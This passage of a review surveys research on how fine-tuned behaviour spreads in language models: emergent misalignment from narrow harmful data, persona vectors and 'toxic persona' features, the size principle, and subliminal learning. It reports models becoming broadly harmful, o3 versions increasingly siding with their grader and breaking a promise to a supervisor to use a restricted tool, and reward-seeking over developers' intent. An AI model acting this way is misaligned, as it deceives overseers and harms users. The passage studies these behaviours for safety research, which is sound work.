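In a related experiment, Askin and colleagues measured individual combinations. They took a model that had learned to give harmful answers in one combination and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-14B to match that model's word-by-word probabilities, a method called distillation. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from two of these copies.

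| Test prompts | Copy of a model trained on medical tutoring | Copy of a model trained on sports summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65 | 9 |
| Medical advice | 75 | 22 |
| Financial tutoring | 45 | 11 |
| Sports summaries | 26 | 25 |

The first copy was more harmful on medical advice than on medical tutoring, even though medical tutoring was the combination its teacher had learned. A generalization gradient is highest at the trained case, so a gradient alone can't explain this result. Advice prompts may leave more room for harmful answers. Askin and colleagues call this a prompt's "EM surface" and had a language model rate it as low, medium or high from the prompt alone. Prompts with higher ratings produced more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. A forecast therefore seems to need at least two measures, a prompt's distance from the training data and how easily the prompt allows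 a harmful answer.

The spread also looks asymmetric. Medical tutoring produced 26 per cent misalignment on sports summaries, but sports summaries produced only 9 per cent on medical tutoring. Much of this difference comes from how strongly each copy learned the harmful behaviour. Relative to each copy's rate on its teacher's own combination, the spread was 0.40 (26/65) from medical tutoring to sports summaries and about 0.35 (9/25) in the other direction.

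### A replication in an artificial language

Because tasks and topics in natural language overlap in ways that are hard to measure, Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invented language and a small model trained from scratch. Each prompt was a sequence of symbols standing for a chain of ideas. The topic determined which ideas could occur and how likely each was to follow another. The task determined which ideas belonged in the answer, and each task had two valid answers, such as the last idea in the chain and the first. They trained the model to give one kind of answer everywhere, then briefly fine-tuned it to give the other kind for a single combination of topic and task. Neither kind of answer is harmful, so the experiment can show how a change spreads but nothing specific to harm.

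In one version with five topics and six tasks, the fine-tuned answer became 84 to 93 percentage points more common on the trained task in every topic, including one that shared almost nothing with the trained topic. On the other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points. It was largest for tasks that, like the trained one, required choosing an idea by its position or by how often it occurred.

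A second version graded the similarity of both topics and tasks. Greater similarity of either kind increased the spread of misalignment, but task similarity had the stronger effect. The researchers measured task similarity by the overlap between two sets of ideas and topic similarity by the chances of moving from one idea to another. Comparing the two effects depends on these scales, and there is no obvious way to equate a step on one with a step on the other. The near-total spread to an unrelated topic in the first version doesn't depend on that comparison.

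The spread also depended on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Across the six tasks, misalignment spread further across topics when the model had already been more accurate on the task. Askin and colleagues suggest that once a model has learned a task well, it may use the same computation for every topic, so changing the computation for one topic changes it for all. On the hardest task in the second version, the spread to other combinations rose from about 7 to 15 per cent as the share of second-kind answers in the original training data rose from about a third to 100 per cent. On the easiest task, this share made little difference. A measure of distance between prompts that ignores how well the model knows each task would not capture either effect.

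### Why does good behaviour return so easily?

Askin and colleagues next tried to repair the harmful models by fine-tuning each on good answers from one of the 12 combinations. A plain gradient predicts that this should work best when the good answers match the original harmful ones. For example, harmful training might raise the log-odds of a harmful answer from −5 by 8 for its own task and by 4 for the other three. The chance of a harmful answer would then be 95 per cent for the trained task and 27 per cent for each of the others. If good training has the same effects in reverse, good answers for the same task would return every task to 0.7 per cent. Good answers for a different task would leave the original task at 27 per cent and the average over the four tasks at about 7 per cent.

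In the experiment, training on most kinds of good data brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Harmful behaviour had spread less evenly than this. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference.

A Bayesian learner with a strong prior could behave similarly. If harmful training leads it to give most weight to "always answer harmfully", but its prior strongly favours "always answer well" over any mixture of the two, a few good answers on any task would rule out the first hypothesis and restore the second. The hypothesis "harmful in medical advice, good elsewhere" would still be consistent with good answers about sports, so the broad recovery suggests that the models had not learned a strong narrow rule like this. But the researchers measured recovery on the 240 broad prompts, so some harmful behaviour could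 have remained in the combination where it started.

### Training on one value and measuring the others

Emergent misalignment involves one general kind of harm. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity could predict the effects of training on many different values. They took 66 values from the AI company Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and respecting a user's choices. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 values and measured how the training affected all 66. They did this for four models and two training methods, one using sample answers and the other using pairs in which one answer fits the value better.

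To measure a value, the researchers gave the model situations in which that value conflicted with another, so that it had to choose between them. This resembles Brown and Young's method of placing two objects in a maze, and it measures something closer to a learned goal than a harmfulness score does. If *a* is the model's average score for following the second value before training, and *a′* is the score afterwards, the effect of training on the first value is

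(a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) ÷ a if it falls.

For example, if the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, training has closed half the remaining gap and the effect is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect is −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then compared several ways of measuring the similarity of two values before training. One used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that separate responses showing a trait from responses lacking it. For each value, they had the model write answers supporting it and answers opposing it, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get the value's vector. The similarity of two values was the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Another method compared only the values' written descriptions, using a standard program that measures how similar texts are in meaning.

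Similarity between descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the effects of training. The best activation-based measures, which include persona vectors, reached 0.45. Comparing the texts of the sample answers did much better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as comparing activations. So part of the advantage of activations over descriptions comes from looking at what a value involves in practice. Two values can have similar descriptions but call for different answers, or the reverse.

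The researchers also calculated how well any symmetric measure could predict the effects. Training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty, and a single distance between them can't represent both effects. When the researchers replaced each pair of effects with its average, the averages had a correlation of 0.89 with the original effects. Asymmetry therefore accounts for only a small part of what persona vectors fail to predict. The 0.89 limit may be somewhat too high, because the averages contain the same measurement errors as the original effects.

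Suppose a developer uses one of these measures to predict which of two effects will be larger. If the measures followed a normal distribution, the developer would be right about 65 per cent of the time with a rank correlation of 0.45, 52 per cent with 0.05, and 86 per cent with 0.89. Persona vectors are clearly better than guessing, but not reliable enough to rely on for a single comparison.

Liu and colleagues chose the layer for each persona vector by testing how strongly the vector changed the model's answers, without looking at the training effects they wanted to predict, which gives their forecast an advantage over that of Li and colleagues. The similarities were also largely consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, so similarities measured in one model might help forecast the effects of training another. This is more encouraging than Ramanauskas and Şimşek's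 maze experiments, where agents with identical training could end up with opposite preferences.

The test left out conflicts between the most similar values (116 of the 2,145 possible pairs) because it is hard to write a situation in which they call for different actions. Liu and colleagues still scored how training on each value affected its close neighbours, using conflicts between those neighbours and other values. The omission could raise the scores of similar pairs, because a model trained on one value never had to choose it over a close neighbour. The bias should be small, since each pair supplied only about 5 of the roughly 340 situations that tested a value. But the experiment can't show which of two very similar values a model would follow when they conflict, and goal misgeneralization often depends on that kind of choice.

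Training on one value sometimes reduced a model's adherence to another. In one model, the most extreme effect was −0.79, which means that training removed most of the model's adherence to the other value. Unlike Shepard's curve, persona vectors can represent such conflicts, because they can point in opposite directions.

### Does the spread follow an exponential curve?

Across these experiments, a trained behaviour usually spreads more to nearer cases, but obvious human measures of nearness can predict the spread poorly. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues made useful forecasts from the model's own activations. Askin and colleagues didn't measure distances inside their language models, but they found that a prompt's topic, perhaps the first thing a person would compare, mattered less than the task. But Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*,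 trained a small model to reproduce public opinion and found that the spread to new topics depended on how closely related the topics were.

This supports the weakest of the three claims about similarity, which is only about the direction of the effect. A rank correlation can't test the second claim, that the fall-off is exponential. For example, harmfulness scores of 80, 40, 20 and 10 at four evenly spaced distances fall exponentially, but they have the same rank correlation with distance (−1) as scores of 80, 75, 70 and 10, which fall only slightly until the last step.

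The Pearson correlation that Li and colleagues report doesn't settle whether the relationship is exponential or linear either. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and over a short range an exponential is almost straight. For example, between distances of 0 and 0.5, the curve e^(−d) stays within about 0.025 of the straight line joining its ends. Scatter in the scores would easily hide such a small bend.

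None of these studies fits a specific curve, such as an exponential or a Gaussian, to the decline, and no such fit has turned up elsewhere in the literature on emergent misalignment. The shape of the decline would help identify its cause. The kernel calculation predicts a straight line with cosine distance if fine-tuning changes only the output layer and the activations have equal length. An exponential decline would need another cause, such as changes in the earlier layers or the conversion of outputs into probabilities. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to choose the layer and the distance measure in advance, sample many answers to each prompt, account for how much opportunity each prompt gives for a harmful answer, and compare the curves on prompts they had not used for fitting.

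They would also need to reconsider where they measure distance from. Shepard's curve starts at a single trained case, while Li and colleagues measure from the centre of thousands of training examples. If half the examples lie at −3 on some scale and half at 3, a prompt at 0 is at the centre but 3 units from the nearest example. A dataset concentrated at 0 has the same centre. Distance from the centre therefore can't distinguish narrow from broad training data, and it ignores the number of examples. The breadth of the data and the number of examples both affect how far a learner that follows the size principle generalizes.

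## Tests of the size principle in prompts and in training

A language model could follow the size principle when it reads examples in a prompt or when it trains on them. Reading a prompt leaves the model's parameters fixed, so any narrowing of its generalizations has to come from earlier learning, whereas training changes the parameters. A model might therefore narrow in one setting but not the other. For example, it might treat three Dalmatians in a prompt as a hint that the topic is Dalmatians, even though training on the same three would push its parameters towards a rule about dogs. The prompt experiments are closer to the human ones, but models learn their goals in training.

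### The number game in a prompt

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave Tenenbaum's number game to o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. They took 255 sets of one to four example numbers from an existing study of people. The sets came from 79 concepts, such as the squares or the numbers one greater than a power of two. For each set, they asked o1-mini whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept, and averaged its answers over ten trials. In the human data, at least nine people had answered each question.

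They compared both sets of answers with a Bayesian model much like Tenenbaum's, whose hypotheses included intervals that contain a single number. Then they removed parts of the model to see which mattered. The table shows the average divergence between the Bayesian predictions and the actual answers, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (maximum disagreement).

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
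|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable hypothesis only, with no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hypothesis with the highest likelihood only, with no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Removing the size principle made the predictions worse for o1-mini and slightly better for people. O1-mini's narrow generalization from single examples may explain this more simply than the idea that it follows the size principle more closely than people do. After seeing one number, o1-mini accepted hardly any others, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a rule with the example. A Bayesian model without the size principle generalizes widely from one example, so it was bound to fit o1-mini badly on those sets, whether or not o1-mini weighs hypotheses by their size.

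The version in the last row fitted o1-mini best. It uses the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which is always the smallest one that contains the examples. After 15 alone, that is the interval containing only 15, so this version doesn't generalize. After 15 and 70, the smallest interval has 56 members while the multiples of five have only 20, so it switches to the rule. o1-mini showed the same pattern, staying with the single number in the first case and following a rule in the second. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini relies on likelihood and gives little weight to prior plausibility.

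These results don't isolate the size principle's distinctive effect, which is that extra examples from the same set should narrow generalization. With several examples instead of one, o1-mini accepted more new numbers because it began to recognize rules. A better test would start with 10 and 70 and add more multiples of ten. If the multiples of five and the multiples of ten were the only candidate sets, and were equally plausible before any examples, the probability that 15 belongs should fall from 0.20 after two examples to 0.06 after four.

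The human result is also weak evidence against the size principle, which had clearly improved the fit in Tenenbaum's original experiment. The full model in the table split its prior equally between rules and intervals. Giving rules nine tenths of the prior lowered the divergence from people to 0.30, which improved the fit more than dropping the size principle did. The Bayesian model also lacked many of the more complicated rules behind the example sets, so it is harder to tell which part of the model caused the poor fit.

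Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, which generalized less than o1-mini and showed less systematic patterns. All four models date from 2024, several generations ago, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Adding premises to an argument

Property induction also tests whether extra examples narrow a conclusion. Psychologists tell people that some animals have an unfamiliar property and ask whether others have it too. Suppose a learner considers 50 kinds of mammal, 5 of them bears, and initially finds it 20 times as plausible that all the mammals share the property as that only the bears do. Under the size principle, these odds fall by a factor of ten with each kind of bear said to have the property. The probability that horses have it is then 0.67 after one kind of bear, 0.17 after two and 0.02 after three.

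*Inductive Reasoning in Humans and Large Language Models* (Han, Ransom, Perfors and Kemp, 2024) compared people's judgments of many inductive arguments with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 reproduced most of the human patterns, at least qualitatively. The one notable exception was non-monotonicity, where adding a premise weakens a conclusion.

This is some evidence that GPT-4 didn't narrow its conclusions as people do, but non-monotonicity can have causes other than the size principle. For example, people are less convinced that all birds have a property when told that crows, peacocks and rabbits have it than when told only about crows and peacocks. The size principle doesn't predict this, because a category that includes both crows and rabbits probably includes the other birds too. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its failure may be little evidence about later models.

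### More narrow examples, more broad misalignment

In Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, the training examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user in any task". The first rule covers only a small part of the behaviour that the second covers, so under the size principle every further example should favour the first. With enough examples, the model should write insecure code and behave normally on other tasks.

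Betley and colleagues found the opposite in their original report of the effect, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on 500, 2,000 or 6,000 distinct examples of insecure code, repeating the smaller sets so that every model trained for the same number of steps. Models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned on unrelated questions.

It is unclear how a learner that follows the size principle should count a repeated example. If each repetition counts as a new draw from the concept, all three datasets provide equally strong evidence for the narrow rule. If only distinct examples count, the largest dataset provides the strongest evidence for it. In either case, the largest dataset should not cause the most misalignment.

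A defender of the size principle could reply that a model learns less of everything from a small dataset and can't generalize a lesson it hasn't learned. Its generalization might begin to narrow only after it has learned the lesson. Experiments on small language models make the first half of this reply plausible. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained models from scratch on sentences of invented words. Each sentence contained three words followed by the same three words in a different order, as in A B C B A C. They then tested whether a model preferred this order to one it had never seen, using words that had not occurred in its training sentences.

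After four passes through the data, models trained on 4,000 sentences or fewer had not learned the rule. After ten passes, they still learned nothing from 1,000 sentences but learned something from 2,000. (14-month-old infants have learned a word-order rule from eight sentences repeated four times.) Over this range, more data made the models generalize more widely, because they moved from knowing particular sentences to knowing a rule.

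But these experiments can't separate the effect of varied examples from the effect of more training. Four passes through 4,000 sentences make 16,000 presentations, and ten passes through 2,000 make 20,000, so the models that learned something may just have trained for longer. Betley and colleagues ruled out that explanation by holding the number of training steps constant. Even so, 500 examples seen 12 times each may teach less than 6,000 examples seen once, if the model memorizes particular pieces of code.

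The best way to test the reply is to compare models that have learned the narrow task equally well. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by fine-tuning on one narrow dataset with many learning schedules. None of the strong runs behaved better on broad questions while reaching a similar or lower training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task, which also counts against the reply. If narrowing began once a model had learned the task, further training should have reduced the spread.

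These comparisons depend on how researchers measure misalignment and on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that changing the judge or threshold can substantially shift the amount of misalignment measured in the same answers. A small difference in misalignment between two dataset sizes would therefore mean little. However, defending the size principle would require the effect of dataset size to reverse, and these experiments show no sign of that.

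### Why the broad solution wins

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why models learn the broad rule in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first had to establish that a model can learn the narrow one. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice normally produces broad misalignment. The researchers added a penalty for changing the model's answers to questions outside medicine, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its original answers. The quantity that training reduced was then

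loss on the medical answers + β × change in the answers elsewhere,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice while behaving normally on other subjects. The network can therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

They then compared the two solutions in three ways. The broad solution was more efficient. For a change of a given size to the model, it achieved a lower loss on the medical data, even though that data covered only medicine. It was also more stable, since its loss rose less when the researchers disturbed each solution slightly. Finally, it altered the model's predictions on ordinary text, of the kind seen in pretraining, more than the other solution did. This suggests that general misalignment corresponds to a distinction that the model already used for predicting text.

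None of these measures counts the cases a hypothesis covers, which is its size in the Bayesian sense. They are closer to a prior, because they describe what is easy for the network to learn given its structure and earlier training. But unlike the influence of a Bayesian prior, a difference in efficiency may not fade as the data grow. If the broad solution's average loss is lower by only 0.001 per example, a Bayesian learner's odds in its favour grow by a factor of e^6, or about 400, over 6,000 examples. Additional narrow data would then strengthen the broad solution, as Betley and colleagues observed.

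The broad solution's advantage per example might disappear with a larger change to the model, which could let the narrow solution fit the data just as well. The size principle could still favour the narrow solution if the loss penalized a rule for covering many prompts, but developers usually compute the fine-tuning loss on responses alone, which omits that penalty.

Soligo and colleagues' penalty works differently from the size principle, which would need only the medical examples. The penalty also trains the model to keep its answers the same on questions outside medicine, which amounts to giving it counterexamples to the broad rule.

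### Counterexamples and size penalties

The same distinction matters whenever someone chooses training data to control a learned goal. Suppose the model that learns to answer in rhyme can be asked about ten equally common topics and initially gives equal probability to three rules: rhyme only about medicine, rhyme about any of five sciences including medicine, or rhyme about everything. The table gives the probability that each of two learners will rhyme when asked about cooking. One follows the size principle, with a rule's size equal to the number of topics it covers, and the other ignores size.

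| Training examples | With the size principle | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One rhymed answer about medicine | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Three rhymed answers about medicine | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Two rhymed answers about medicine and one about physics | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| One rhymed answer each about medicine, physics and history | 1 | 1 |
| Three rhymed answers about medicine and a prose answer about history | 0 | 0 |

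For both learners, a rhymed answer about physics rules out "rhyme only about medicine", but only a prose answer can rule out "rhyme about everything". If the examples include no prose answer, only the size penalty counts against the broad rule, and only one of the two learners applies that penalty.

Both learners generalize further as the training topics become more varied, so finding that varied training makes a model's behaviour spread more widely would not be evidence for the size principle. The learners differ in how they respond to more examples of the same kind, as the first two rows show. Betley and colleagues made this comparison when they changed the number of insecure-code examples.

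Real networks, however, don't necessarily discard a rule after one counterexample. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents kept pursuing the wrong goal despite many counterexamples. Some theories of human learning also allow rules to have exceptions. The linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle states that a learner will adopt a rule covering *N* items if no more than *N*/ln *N* of them are exceptions. For 16 items, the limit is 5.77. Infants aged 14 months learned a word-order rule from 16 sentences when five were exceptions, but not when six were.

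Friedman and colleagues tested whether their small language models had the same sharp limit by replacing some of the training sentences with exceptions. The models often learned the rule well with more exceptions than the limit allows. In six tests, accuracy never changed significantly at the predicted limit, which suggests that exceptions weaken a rule gradually in these models. So a forecast for a network would have to specify how many counterexamples are needed, which neither the size principle nor simple elimination does.

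Counterexamples can also seem more effective than they are. Askin and colleagues had found that good answers on almost any task largely removed emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good answers also seemed to remove it almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, the models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. This doesn't show that length explains Askin and colleagues' finding, but a developer should check for such differences before concluding that a few good examples have refuted a broad rule.

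### Varied training and general strategies

The forum post *Physics of RL* suggests a further reason why reinforcement learning on many kinds of task can favour a broad strategy. It hypothesises that more varied training makes a model more likely to adopt a general strategy of working out what will earn reward and doing that. Variety is thus one possible training pressure on a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, which separates the training pressures on a trait and measures each one.

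To see how this could happen, suppose a developer divides 1,000 training steps equally among several environments. In each one, the model can improve a local habit that works only there or a general strategy that works everywhere. A step in one environment doesn't improve the local habits for the others, but it improves the general strategy in each of them half as much as a step taken there would.

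| Number of environments | Steps that improve each local habit | Equivalent steps for the general strategy in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 |

Dividing the training among more environments gives each local habit much less training but hardly affects the general strategy. If only a tenth of the benefit carried over between environments instead of half, the general strategy would still receive the equivalent of about 109 steps in each of 100 environments, compared with 10 for a local habit. This carry-over plays the role of a generalization gradient, so similarity still matters, but here it determines how fast a strategy improves.

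*Physics of RL* develops a fuller model of this kind. For each environment, it tracks how often the model being trained reasons about reward and how well it performs with and without that reasoning. In one version, the environments are points in a space, and learning carries over between them according to their similarity. In simulations of this version, reasoning about reward became more common as the number of environments grew. This result required such reasoning to improve performance on average and to carry over at least as well as more direct skills.

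The rarer the model's reasoning about reward is at first, the more environments it takes for that reasoning to prevail. On logarithmic scales the boundary is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor.

*Physics of RL* presents these results as hypotheses because they come from simulations of equations, not from a trained language model. It assumes a sharp division between attempts that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. It also assumes that getting better at a task without such reasoning never helps the model perform the task with it, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

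### When the broad goal is the reward itself

Reward-seeking is a broad goal that more varied training may be unable to rule out. A model seeks reward if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and lets them guide its behaviour. The grader is whatever process scores its answers. In one test, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

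Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to measure this tendency by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code and users who preferred another style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The difference between the copies,

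rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when the users prefer it,

shows how far the model sides with the grader. Comparing two copies matters because a single set of documents could make a style more common just by mentioning it often, or by leading the model to think that users want it too.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how much the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little.

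They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, the roles were reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
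|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. After reading either set of documents, the early version broke its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in some training levels made agents pursue it far more reliably, but Højmark and colleagues argue that adding similar variation to training may not prevent reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward does so in the new situations too, so it scores as well as a model with the intended goal. If the grader makes a mistake, training favors reward-seeking over the intended goal, because the rewarded answer conflicts with the intended goal but fits the goal of pleasing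 the grader.

The size principle also can't distinguish "do what the developer wants" from "do what the grader rewards" if each calls for one action in every situation. The two goals are then equal in size, so examples on which they agree favour neither, however many there are. A learner that follows the size principle would prefer a narrower goal, such as "do what the grader rewards in coding tasks", if it had seen only coding tasks. But training on varied tasks rules out that narrower goal and leaves the two broad ones tied.

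The o3 results fit the prediction that reinforcement learning can favour a general strategy, but they don't test the effect of variety, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from the same training run rather than runs with more and fewer kinds of task. The o3 results also may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce them with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison why the results differed.

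A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments while keeping total training constant. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar experiment, in which researchers would first fine-tune a model to sometimes reason about reward, then train copies of it on smaller and larger sets of environments. If the theory is right, a weaker initial tendency to reason about reward should be enough for reward-seeking to take over when the set is larger.

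## When behaviour spreads through an inferred character or cue

Some fine-tuned behaviour appears in situations that have almost nothing in common with the training data. In a 2025 paper on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained a language model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example claiming that the United States has 38 states. Distance from the training data does little to explain this, because using old bird names doesn't imply any particular answer to a question about states.

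The main rival explanation is that fine-tuning changes what sort of character the model imitates. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea for AI assistants. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people and fictional characters, or personas. Developers then train it to write the replies of one character, the Assistant. On this view, every training example is also evidence about who the Assistant is. For example, someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the United States had 38 states, and someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic.

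### Characters as hypotheses

In its formal version, *the persona selection model* is a Bayesian theory. Pretraining supplies a prior distribution over characters. Each training example, with prompt *x* and response *y*, then raises the weight of the characters likely to give that response and lowers the weight of the others. After *n* examples, the weight of character *h* is

p(h) × p(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, h).

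Tenenbaum's account of the number game has the same form, with sets of numbers in place of characters. But when the hypotheses are characters, each factor in the likelihood is the probability of a response given its prompt. So, as under weak sampling, narrow data don't favour a narrow hypothesis, and the prior determines how far the behaviour spreads.

Suppose a model can infer only three characters: one who means well everywhere, one who is malicious everywhere, and one who is malicious only in contexts that involve code. The well-meaning character writes insecure code unasked with probability 0.05, and the two malicious characters do so with probability 0.9. In ordinary conversation, the character who is malicious everywhere gives a good answer half the time, and the other two always give one. All three usually write insecure code if the user asks for it.

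| Training examples | Means well | Malicious everywhere | Malicious only around code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Five insecure programs, unasked | under 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| The same five, and ten good answers in conversation | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Five insecure programs that the user requested | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The second row describes emergent misalignment. The last row fits Betley and colleagues' finding that models didn't become broadly misaligned when users had requested the insecure code. Developers use the same idea in inoculation prompting, by adding an instruction to the training prompts that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable, so it is no longer evidence of bad character.

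The account also covers training that contains no examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and consider the strict claim that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model "somewhat too strong". The account does not easily explain, for example, why some meaningless strings of text make a model comply with harmful requests, since it is hard to see what such a string would reveal about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to flaws in the model's imitation of the Assistant. That may be right, but a theory that can explain failures this way is harder to refute.

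### Looking for characters inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

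Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The researchers named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

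The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data, the feature became noticeably more active at only 5 per cent, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. However, this warning requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, whereas Li and colleagues' distances are available beforehand.

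Another of their comparisons is harder for a distance theory to explain. For each subject, Wang and colleagues wrote one set of questions and paired it with obviously wrong answers in one dataset and subtly wrong answers in another. Models trained on the obviously wrong answers had more active sarcasm features and were more likely to recommend illegal actions or give absurd answers. Both datasets contain the same prompts, so a theory based only on distance from the training prompts would predict the same behaviour from both.

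These characters seem to originate in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent by strengthening single features. When they searched a million web documents for where the features came from, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. Persona vectors, which Liu and colleagues used to forecast how training on one value would affect others, also form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they change throughout pretraining, but that most of the change happens near the start.

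Marks and colleagues draw on a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others, who found that the same persona vectors are involved whether a trait comes from training data, a system prompt or examples in the prompt. This suggests that fine-tuning and prompting select a character in a similar way. But a feature shared by villains' speeches and bad medical advice also puts them close together in the model's representation space, at least along one direction. Finding such a feature therefore doesn't show whether behaviour spreads from one to the other because the model infers a character or because the two are close together.

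### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers tell a "teacher" model that its favourite colour is emerald and have it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. The student becomes more likely to answer "emerald" when asked for its favourite colour.

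A Bayesian could treat the numbers as evidence about their author. Very weak evidence from each list would be enough, because it accumulates. If an author who loves emerald were 0.1 per cent more likely than another author to write each of 10,000 lists, the odds in favour of such an author would grow by a factor of 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a student model picks up other traits along with the teacher's. They used 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities, and measured the increase in each answer's log-probability. In all 30 combinations of model, trait category and training method, traits spread more within groups, such as shades of one colour, than between groups. Another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases, and in 508 of those, a trait from the teacher's own group did. For instance,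 the emerald teacher increased the log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

This is a similarity pattern among traits, although the training data are only numbers. It also resembles what we would expect if the numbers identified their author only roughly, as someone who likes greenish colours. The best predictor Zhao and Zhong tried came from the model's activations. They recorded how the instruction about emerald changed the teacher's activations, added a fraction of that change to the untrained student's, and noted which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings, these changes in likelihood correlated with the effects of training at 0.35 to 0.81.

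However, subliminal learning may not need a character at all. A training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's changes parameters that also produce the student's answers about colour. If student and teacher started out identical, those changes tend to make the student more like the teacher in other ways too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it writes the data. If so, a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions needn't produce similar numbers, though Zhao and Zhong's groups count against this, at least as a general rule. The student would also have to share the teacher's starting parameters.

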